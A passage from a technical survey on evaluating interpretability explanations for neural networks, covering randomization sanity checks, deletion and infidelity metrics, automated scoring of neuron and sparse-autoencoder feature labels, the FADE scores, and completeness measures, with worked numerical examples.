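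Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer may have little effect. In a test by Bertolini and colleagues, a ResNet18 with one randomized layer still classified 63.7% of images correctly, compared with 74.2% for the intact network. For most of the other layers they tried, randomizing the layer brought accuracy below 5%. A map that barely changes is a bad sign only if the network has changed a lot, so an evaluator should check the network's outputs first.

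The choice of task can cause false failures too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A correct map for a trained network will highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, merely by preserving the shape of the input. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as pairs of photographs where only one determines the label. In one pair, an espresso appears beside a baboon and the correct label is "espresso". Maps for the random network marked both pictures, while for the trained network, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp marked only the espresso.

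Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that the randomization check can show which of two methods is better. Deletion tests support this doubt. Binder and colleagues found that Guided BackProp, despite failing the check, predicted the effect of covering parts of an image much better than three gradient-based methods that score better on it. It would therefore be a mistake to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomization.

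### A random network as a baseline for features

Randomization tests a slightly different claim for feature dictionaries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored how well the labels predicted where the features fired.

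In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models but narrowed in larger ones. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

The labels for the random networks could still be correct. A random network passes on some of the structure of its input, so it can easily have a feature that fires on one particular word, and a label naming that word is correct. The high score is therefore evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned a concept. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones.

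Other measures separate trained from random networks to varying degrees. On Pythia-1B, *SAEBench* (2025) reports only slightly higher label scores for the trained network, but much better results when a probe had to recover a concept from a few features. The random network scored higher on another measure, targeted probe perturbation. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how strongly each feature after a layer reacts to each feature before it. Fewer of these connections were strong in trained networks than in random ones, which suggests that training creates organized computation.

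*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends routinely comparing results from a trained network with results from one with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. The paper reports a similar result from BERT, a language model. Even when BERT's weights were random, a probe could predict somewhat better than chance whether a film review was positive. A probe's accuracy on a trained network should therefore be compared with its accuracy on a random one, which is often well above chance. In *SAEBench*, probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained network and 84% for the random one.

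### Models and data with a known answer

Randomization can only rule out bad explanations, so confirming a good one requires a case where the right answer is known. In what Nauta and colleagues call the white-box check, the evaluator applies the method to a simple, transparent model as if it were opaque, then compares the explanation with the model's actual rules. If the model is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0x_2$ and the method gives $x_2$ any importance, the explanation is wrong. For representations, one could generate many activations from chosen directions, like those for "dogs" and "jump" in the earlier toy case, and check whether the method recovers those directions.

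This test detects both false statements and omissions, so it measures reasoning-completeness as well as correctness. A failure is strong evidence against the method because nobody disputes the right answer. But a method that works on a linear model with two inputs may not work on a network with billions of weights, so a pass is weaker evidence.

An evaluator can test explanations of a real neural network by training it on synthetic data in which only one cue is useful for the task, then checking whether the explanation identifies that cue. For example, Oramas and colleagues generated pictures of flowers in which only the color of a certain part distinguished the classes, then checked whether their explanations marked that part.

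The test's weakness is that it assumes the network learned the intended cue. Nauta and colleagues advise checking the network's accuracy before relying on the test. In Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, the networks trained on modified digits reached 99% accuracy, so they had almost certainly learned to use the right object. The network trained on pairs of photographs reached only about 77%. If a map for one of its mistakes highlighted the baboon, the map could be correctly showing that the network had used the wrong object.

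An explanation is incorrect if the network has clearly learned the cue but the explanation identifies something else. An explanation that identifies the cue is right about which input mattered, but may be wrong about how the network combined it with others. Real data also usually contain several overlapping cues, so a correct explanation is harder to produce than in the test.

### Deleting what the explanation names

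Deletion tests don't need a known answer and can run on the actual network and data of interest. In the simplest version, the evaluator removes one part of the input and checks whether the output changes in proportion to that part's importance score, which should be zero if the part has no effect.

In the cumulative version described earlier, which removes the highest-ranked parts first, a steep early drop in the output curve supports the ranking. The plot should always include a curve for a random ranking, because deleting almost anything from an input tends to lower the output. The insertion curve instead starts from a blurred image and restores the parts in order of importance, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is correct.

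A small model shows the main difficulty. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be inputs that are either 0 or 1, and let the model's score be

$$s = 0.6\,[a \text{ or } b] + 0.4\,c$$

The bracket is 1 if at least one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 1. Deleting only $a$ or only $b$ doesn't change the score, because the other keeps the bracket at 1. Deleting $c$ lowers the score by 0.4. In a test that deletes one input at a time, only $c$ would appear to matter, but deleting $a$ and $b$ together lowers the score by 0.6.

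Real networks have similar backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers removed a component and the behavior did not change because other pathways compensated. If deleting a component has no effect, then, the network can do without it but may still have used it before the deletion.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a more general measure, infidelity, which allows for deleting several inputs at once:

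$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance scores and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the evaluator chooses. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in the model's score that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better.

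The result depends heavily on which changes the evaluator makes. Suppose one explanation of the small model gives $(a, b, c)$ the scores $(0, 0, 0.4)$ and another gives them $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$. If the evaluator deletes one input at a time, the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.06. If the evaluator deletes all three at once, the actual drop is 1, so the first has an infidelity of 0.36 and the second 0.

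Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes. Plain gradients do so for extremely small changes to single inputs. Shapley values average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, which gives $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$ here. They achieve the lowest infidelity for a certain mixture of larger deletions. A low infidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports which changes they made.

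### Two measures that rank explanations oppositely

Some explanations list the important parts of an input without scoring them. Such a list is called a rationale. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales in text, which look at what happens when only the rationale remains and when only the rationale is missing. Write $x^R$ for the input reduced to the rationale $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ removed:

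$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The names are confusing because low sufficiency is good. It means the rationale alone keeps the score high. High comprehensiveness is also good, because it means the score drops when the rationale is removed. The table shows both metrics for the small model, with all inputs set to 1.

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
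|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, b, c} | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Sufficiency ranks {a} above {c} because $a$ alone supports more of the score than $c$ does. Comprehensiveness ranks {c} above {a} because the other inputs can make up for the loss of $a$, but only partly for the loss of $c$.

The rationale containing every input gets a perfect result on both measures, although a reader learns nothing from it, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of the same length. The measures also don't penalize false additions. If the input had a fourth part $d$ that the model never used, adding $d$ to any rationale would leave both measures unchanged. This is a good reason to follow Nauta and colleagues in classifying such tests under output-completeness instead of correctness. The tests show whether the named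 parts together account for the output, but not whether the model used each one.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such disagreements to three choices: which comparisons the evaluator makes, how the evaluator assesses each one, and how the evaluator aggregates the assessments into a single number. They write the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ as

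$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

where $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the results.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both compare the model's score on the full input with its score on a reduced input. Sufficiency keeps only the rationale, and a score that stays high favors the explanation. Comprehensiveness removes the rationale, and a drop in the score favors the explanation. Each measure makes a single comparison, so aggregation does not explain why they disagree about {a} and {c}.

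Aggregation matters for importance scores. Infidelity averages the squared errors between predicted and actual drops in the model's output, while faithfulness correlation measures how well the two correlate. An explanation that doubles every correct importance score has high infidelity but can have a perfect correlation.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form. They also constructed a model with four inputs and three explanations of it, where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rate a different explanation best. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation has to be true, but a list of inputs doesn't state what it claims about them. The rationale {a}, for example, is false if it means "the model needs $a$" but true if it means "$a$ alone is enough for most of the score".

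On this view, evaluators should choose the measure that fits how people will use the explanation, rather than look for one correct measure. The main example is a bank that must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for its decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving each of the two factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

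The account explains the disagreement well, but it does not always settle which measure to use. In the bank example, Shanklin and colleagues find good arguments for comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but competing arguments about how to divide joint effects. Evaluators may also be tempted to pick whichever measure favors their own method. They can reduce this temptation by writing down the claim and the measure before they see any results.

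An explanation that scores well on one measure may also fail in another use. Sun (2026) found in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlighted words could score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a language model had used the documents it was given. Measures can also disagree because some are unreliable, a separate problem that later sections cover.

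### Unnatural inputs and retraining

All deletion tests face the earlier objection that the output may change only because the altered input is strange, like a photograph with a black square in it. Comparing the result with those of random deletions of the same size helps, because those inputs are strange too. But the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class, as when the hole has the outline of a dog.

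In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest from every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the training and test images are altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy must come from the lost information.

Nauta and colleagues point out that, after retraining, ROAR no longer tests the original network. Suppose that inputs $a$ and $b$ always have the same value in the data, and the original network uses only $a$, so a correct explanation names $a$. If the evaluator deletes $a$ and retrains, the new network learns to use $b$ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a low score. ROAR is better suited to finding which inputs carry information that no other input provides. It is a particularly poor test of explanations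 of learned representations, because retraining creates new representations.

The alternative is to keep the network and make the deletions look more natural. Researchers have replaced deleted regions with a blurred copy, with values drawn from the original data, or with content from a generative model. For text, Sun describes a version that partly alters the numbers representing each word instead of removing the word. But a realistic replacement may restore the information that the evaluator meant to delete. If a generative model uses the rest of a dog to fill in its deleted ear, the classifier's score will hardly change, even if the classifier had relied on the ear. Deleting scattered pixels has the same problem even when nothing is filled in, because the neighboring pixels contain nearly the same information, so Yeh and colleagues deleted whole squares.

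The objection also applies to changes inside the network. Setting a feature to zero can produce an activation that no real input would cause. Swapping in the feature's value from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons, keeps that value within its normal range, but its combination with the other values may still be unusual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing part of an activation changed the output by switching on an alternate pathway. An effect on the output therefore shows that a direction can influence the network's behavior. Evaluators who want to claim that it does so on ordinary inputs should also check that the effect persists with replacement values that the network commonly produces.

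## Testing whether a label fits a neuron or feature

Labels for neurons and features allow a more direct test than deletion. A label such as "words for dogs" predicts which inputs will activate the unit, and anyone who can run the network can check this. A dictionary may contain thousands or millions of features, so programs now do most of the checking, but their scores can be wrong in several ways.

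### How a program writes and scores a label

First, a program runs the network over a large collection of texts or images and records how strongly the unit responds to each. A language model, the explainer, then receives some of the inputs with strong responses and writes a short label for what they have in common. Another model, the scorer, uses the label to predict how the unit responds to inputs that the explainer did not receive. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

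Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation, in which the scorer predicts a value for every token in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version. A program measures a feature on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens, rescales the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and picks the 20 fragments with the highest values. GPT-4 writes the label from five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulates the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

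Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must give a value for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests that take less compute and need only a yes or no. In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the program marks some tokens and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. Both tests are worth running because a label that names the right word but misses the context that word must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

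The same paper found that the label depends on which examples the explainer is given. Using only the examples that activate the feature most strongly tends to produce concise, specific labels that miss much of what activates it less strongly. Using examples drawn evenly from every level of activation can produce labels too broad to be informative.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose we run an image network on 1,000 images, of which 300 show animals. One neuron fires on all 50 dogs and all 50 cats and on nothing else. The correct label is "dog or cat", but an explainer might have written "dog" or "animal". Two numbers describe how these labels go wrong:

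$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{images that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{images that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{images that activate the neuron}}$$

The table also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating images that fit the label and the share of non-activating images that do not.

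| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| animal | 300 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| dog or cat | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label "dog" is incomplete because it misses half of the images that activate the neuron, although every image it picks out does activate it. "Animal" covers every activating image but is too broad, since two thirds of the images it picks out don't activate the neuron. F1 is higher for "dog", but balanced accuracy is higher for "animal", which is another reason to report precision and recall separately.

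A common way to check labels for image networks is to show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, so a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. For a neuron that responds to dogs, "animal" and even "thing" would do so. Measuring only precision would instead allow labels that are too narrow, such as "poodle", to score as well as "dog".

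### Which measures notice the errors

Oikarinen and colleagues test whether measures of label fit can detect labels that cover too few or too many inputs. They start with a label known to be right and list the inputs it fits. The missing-labels test removes about half of that list at random, and the extra-labels test about doubles it by adding other inputs at random. Both changes make the label worse, so a good measure should give a lower score each time. To pass, a measure must give a noticeably lower score for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on idealized neurons that match a concept perfectly.

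Only five of the 18 measures passed. The table shows the results for the better-known ones.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Failed the missing-labels test | Precision, difference in mean activation |
| Failed the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |

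IoU divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one. AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating input above a random non-activating one. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over every cut-off.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose our 1,000 images belong to a collection of 100,000, and the other 99,000 show no animals. The precision, recall and F1 of "animal" stay the same, but its balanced accuracy rises from 0.89 to 0.999, because the 200 animals the label gets wrong are now a tiny share of the images on which the neuron doesn't fire. Sparse autoencoder features are trained to fire rarely, so this weakness matters most for them.

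Top-and-random sampling, which simulation normally uses, causes the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. In our larger collection, 25 random images have only about a 5% chance of including any of the 200 animals that don't activate the neuron. When they include none, "animal" scores as well as the correct label. Detection often has this weakness too, because accuracy on equal numbers of activating and random non-activating texts equals balanced accuracy.

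One remedy is to use harder non-activating examples. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 random non-activating examples, plus up to 50 that activate another feature with similar decoder weights but not the feature itself. For our neuron, the harder examples might include horses and foxes. The paper also uses texts from separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels.

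Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. They scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored only 0.67. With top-and-random sampling, correlation's score dropped to 0.66.

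They recommend the five measures that passed, though cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They also warn against relying only on inputs generated from the label. Testing the label "dog" only on generated pictures of dogs, for example, would not show whether the neuron also responds to cats.

### Scores that do not depend on the label

Even with a good measure, the test items can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for feature labels. The activating examples are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked, whereas it is almost never marked in the non-activating examples.

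Chen tried a rule that ignores both the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

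The language models were probably not using this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. Still, a high score on such items is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen advises reporting the best such rule next to the score, and checking that the score collapses when the labels are shuffled among features. Shuffling takes little work and should be routine. On ordinary text cut at random places, one scorer's simulations had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

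Fuzzing scores can also depend heavily on a label's wording. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) merely reworded the labels and found that individual features' fuzzing scores changed a lot, while simulation and detection scores mostly held steady. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they studied, but its results still depended heavily on which examples the program happened to draw. Choices like these affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, so small differences between published scores mean little.

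### Testing by observation and by intervention

Huang and colleagues noticed early on that a poor label could have a high simulation score. The labels they tested all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, yet their precision averaged only 0.64, their recall 0.50 and their F1 0.56. Labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

They attributed this to the sampling problem described above. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", five random texts will rarely contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed. They therefore looked for both kinds of error deliberately. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find incomplete labels, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether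 the label covered them.

These are tests by observation, because they don't change anything inside the network. Huang and colleagues also ran a test by intervention. They chose concepts such as numbers and verb tenses and selected neurons for each concept in three ways: by their GPT-4 labels, by how closely their activations tracked the concept, and at random. They then replaced these neurons' values with those from another prompt and checked the answer, as in the earlier example about years. The neurons selected by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks and slightly better for numbers. Those selected by their activations did much better.

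This counts against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of what activates a neuron, because a neuron can have an accurate label and still contribute too little to have a noticeable effect alone. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, and even the best selections needed hundreds of neurons.

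*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an intervention score for features. To compute it, researchers strengthen a feature while the model generates text, then give the text to a scorer. The score is high if the label seems much more likely to the scorer given this text than given text the model generated normally. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, and such output is easy to describe.

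Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL collection contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggested writing labels in a more formal language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, later built one and found that its labels were as accurate as ordinary sentences, but shorter and more consistent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, kept ordinary language but had an AI agent propose several competing labels and test them on prompts designed for the purpose. The resulting labels were better than those written in a single attempt.

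### FADE: four scores for one label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine observation and intervention by giving each label four scores. Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula

$$G = \lvert 2\,\text{AUC} - 1 \rvert$$

AUC is the probability that a random input that fits the label activates the unit more strongly than a random input that does not. A score of 1 means that every input that fits the label activates the unit more strongly than every input that does not, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

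**Clarity** measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the test compares the feature's response to them with its response to random natural texts.

**Responsiveness** uses only natural texts, drawn from both high and lower activations. A language model rates each text as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The program drops the "partly" texts and calculates $G$ from the rest.

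**Purity** uses the same ratings to test whether other things activate the feature too. The program lowers a threshold step by step from the strongest activation and calculates

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At step $j$, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the threshold that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of fitting texts that are above the threshold. Puri and colleagues call $p_j$ precision and $r_j$ recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the feature as predicting the concept.

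**Faithfulness** is the test by intervention. The program multiplies the feature's value by several different factors while the model continues random texts, and a language model judges how many continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the largest share for any factor, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

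If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at best, for example, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2.

The neuron for dogs and cats shows why it helps to have several scores. Suppose it fires equally strongly on all 100 pets. If we use all 1,000 images and count ties as half, the label "dog" has a responsiveness of 0.95 and a purity of 0.5, while "animal" has a responsiveness of 0.33 and a purity of 0.53. Purity alone barely distinguishes the two labels. High responsiveness with low purity suggests that the label omits something, while low values for both suggest that it is too broad.

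Clarity can catch an error that responsiveness and purity miss. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had the label "belt". The natural texts that activate the feature contain the word, so responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because texts that a model writes about belts do not activate the feature.

Because the formula for $G$ takes the absolute value, a feature that fires on everything except dogs would get a perfect clarity score for the label "dog". Puri and colleagues chose the absolute value so that the score would also work for neurons that represent a concept by negative values, but evaluators should therefore check the direction of the effect.

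In FADE evaluations on samples of 1,000 features, labels with high simulation scores often had low purity. The top 10% of one published set of labels, ranked by simulation score, had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole set, and worse purity.

They also compared neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2b with features from sparse autoencoders trained on it. The neurons' labels had higher clarity (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). The features probably have fewer unrelated meanings, but each meaning is harder to describe precisely. Increasing the dictionary size from about 16,000 features to 65,000 lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 and also slightly lowered responsiveness and purity.

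Clarity also depended on which model wrote the labels, rising from 0.39 with a very small model to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Labels based on the words a feature promotes in the output had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for labels based on activating texts) but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). This fits the earlier examples of features whose effects differ from what activates them.

Faithfulness was low throughout, at about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for features. This may be partly because the score misses features that suppress a concept. But other aspects of the score could inflate it, since it is the best result from several attempts and does not depend on whether the altered text still makes sense.

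Recent sparse autoencoders have not solved these problems. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used FADE to test labels for four language models, each with about a billion parameters and its own sparse autoencoder. Only 4% to 10% of the labels reached a clarity of 0.9. When they trained one autoencoder for all four models and wrote a separate label for each model, the figure rose to 22%. Even among the clear labels for the separate autoencoders, average purity was only 0.37 to 0.45 and average faithfulness 0.32 to 0.41.

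### Random networks and random dictionaries

The labels that Heap and colleagues obtained for networks with random weights often scored about as well as labels for trained ones, but some were poor. In one random network, a feature's three strongest examples all fired on the word "small", but the explainer described it as responding to adjectives of size and the nouns they modify. This is the same mistake as the label "animal". Another feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about people or entities with authority over something.

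The trained and random networks differ more clearly when we also count how many different tokens activate each feature. In the random networks, label scores tended to fall as features responded to a wider variety of tokens. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high label scores. These features are better candidates for learned concepts than features that fire on a single word.

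In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite control, keeping the trained network but restricting what the sparse autoencoder could learn. In the mildest version, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the stricter versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder weights at their random starting values.

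The detection test covered labels for 200 features from each dictionary, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature. Average accuracy was 0.88 with the mild restriction and 0.90 with normal training. The restricted dictionaries also came close on an intervention test, scoring 0.73 with the mild restriction against 0.72 without it. The aim in that test is, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

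The mild restriction still allows a lot of learning, so its results don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, like the one here. The stricter versions did clearly worse. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, and with a fixed random decoder, the intervention score fell to about 0.6.

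A good label score for a normal dictionary cannot by itself establish that the dictionary found the directions the network uses, or that the network learned the concept. The evidence for either claim is how far the score exceeds those of the controls when all of them go through the same pipeline, with the same explainer, scorer and choice of examples.

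## Measuring completeness: how much of the representation is covered

An accurate label for one feature explains only that feature. An activation may have dozens of active features, plus a remainder that no feature captures, so an evaluator also needs to know how much of the activation an explanation accounts for. Researchers use "completeness" for at least four measurements of this, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on another.

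| What is complete | What it has to account for | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| A set of importance scores | The squared length of the representation, less a baseline | The scores add up exactly |
| A set of concepts | The accuracy of the model's predictions | 1 |
| A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction | The variance of the activations | 1 |
| A circuit (a subset of the model's parts) | The model's behavior on a task when parts are missing | A difference of 0 |

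### Importance scores that add up

For a model with a single output, importance scores are complete if they add up to that output minus a baseline, which is often the output for a neutral input such as a black image. A representation has hundreds of outputs, so it is unclear what the scores should add up to. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solved this by turning the whole representation into one number:

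$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde{x})$$

Here $f_j$ is entry $j$ of the representation, $x$ is the input to be explained, which stays fixed, and $\tilde{x}$ is the input that the importance method varies. The evaluator runs an ordinary importance method on $g_x$ and gets a score $b_i$ for each input variable. The method has to be linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each. If it is also complete, then

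$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x) \rVert^2 - b_0$$

where $b_0$ is a constant that depends on the baseline.

Take $f(x) = Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

The representation is $(3, 1)$, so $g_x(\tilde{x}) = 3(\tilde{x}_1 + 2\tilde{x}_2) + \tilde{x}_2 = 3\tilde{x}_1 + 7\tilde{x}_2$. With a baseline of zero, the two inputs score 3 and 7. These add up to 10, which is $3^2 + 1^2$.

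If we instead use the baseline input $(0, 1)$, the second input equals its baseline value, so its score drops from 7 to 0. The scores now add up to 3 but are still complete, because $b_0$ has become 7. Evaluators should therefore always report the baseline. They have to choose one, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

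The squared length also gives no credit to an input for switching a neuron off, because a neuron whose value is 0 drops out of $g_x$.

If a method guarantees that its scores add up to the correct sum, the sum is no evidence that the individual scores are right. In the example, scores of 7 and 3 would also add up to 10, and so would 10 and 0. The scores would also add up exactly for a network with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about using the sum as a test, since methods with the guarantee pass automatically. Checking the sum can still reveal bugs in the code.

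Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of these methods' scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output changes near the input. Two models with one input show why. Model A is $x$ and model B is $3x - 2x^2$. Both give 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method gives the input $x = 1$ a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. The plain gradient is not complete, but it captures this difference, since at $x = 1$ it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

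The theorem does not cover linear models, where the scores of 3 and 7 above correctly describe how $g_x$ responds to each input. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which question matters, then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it.

### Recovering predictions from concepts

Concept completeness has no such guarantee, so a high score is more informative. The measure comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The evaluator picks a layer and computes how strongly its activations point along each concept direction, setting weak values to zero. The rest is the procedure from Dembinsky and colleagues' catalog: a second network turns these concept scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers, left unchanged, predict from them. The completeness score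 is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the original accuracy, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model sorts animals into 50 classes with 90% accuracy, and the concepts alone allow 80%, then $\eta = 0.78/0.88 \approx 0.89$.

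Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't be calculated one concept at a time. Suppose a model's output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing all but one of the concepts leaves accuracy at 50%, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts.

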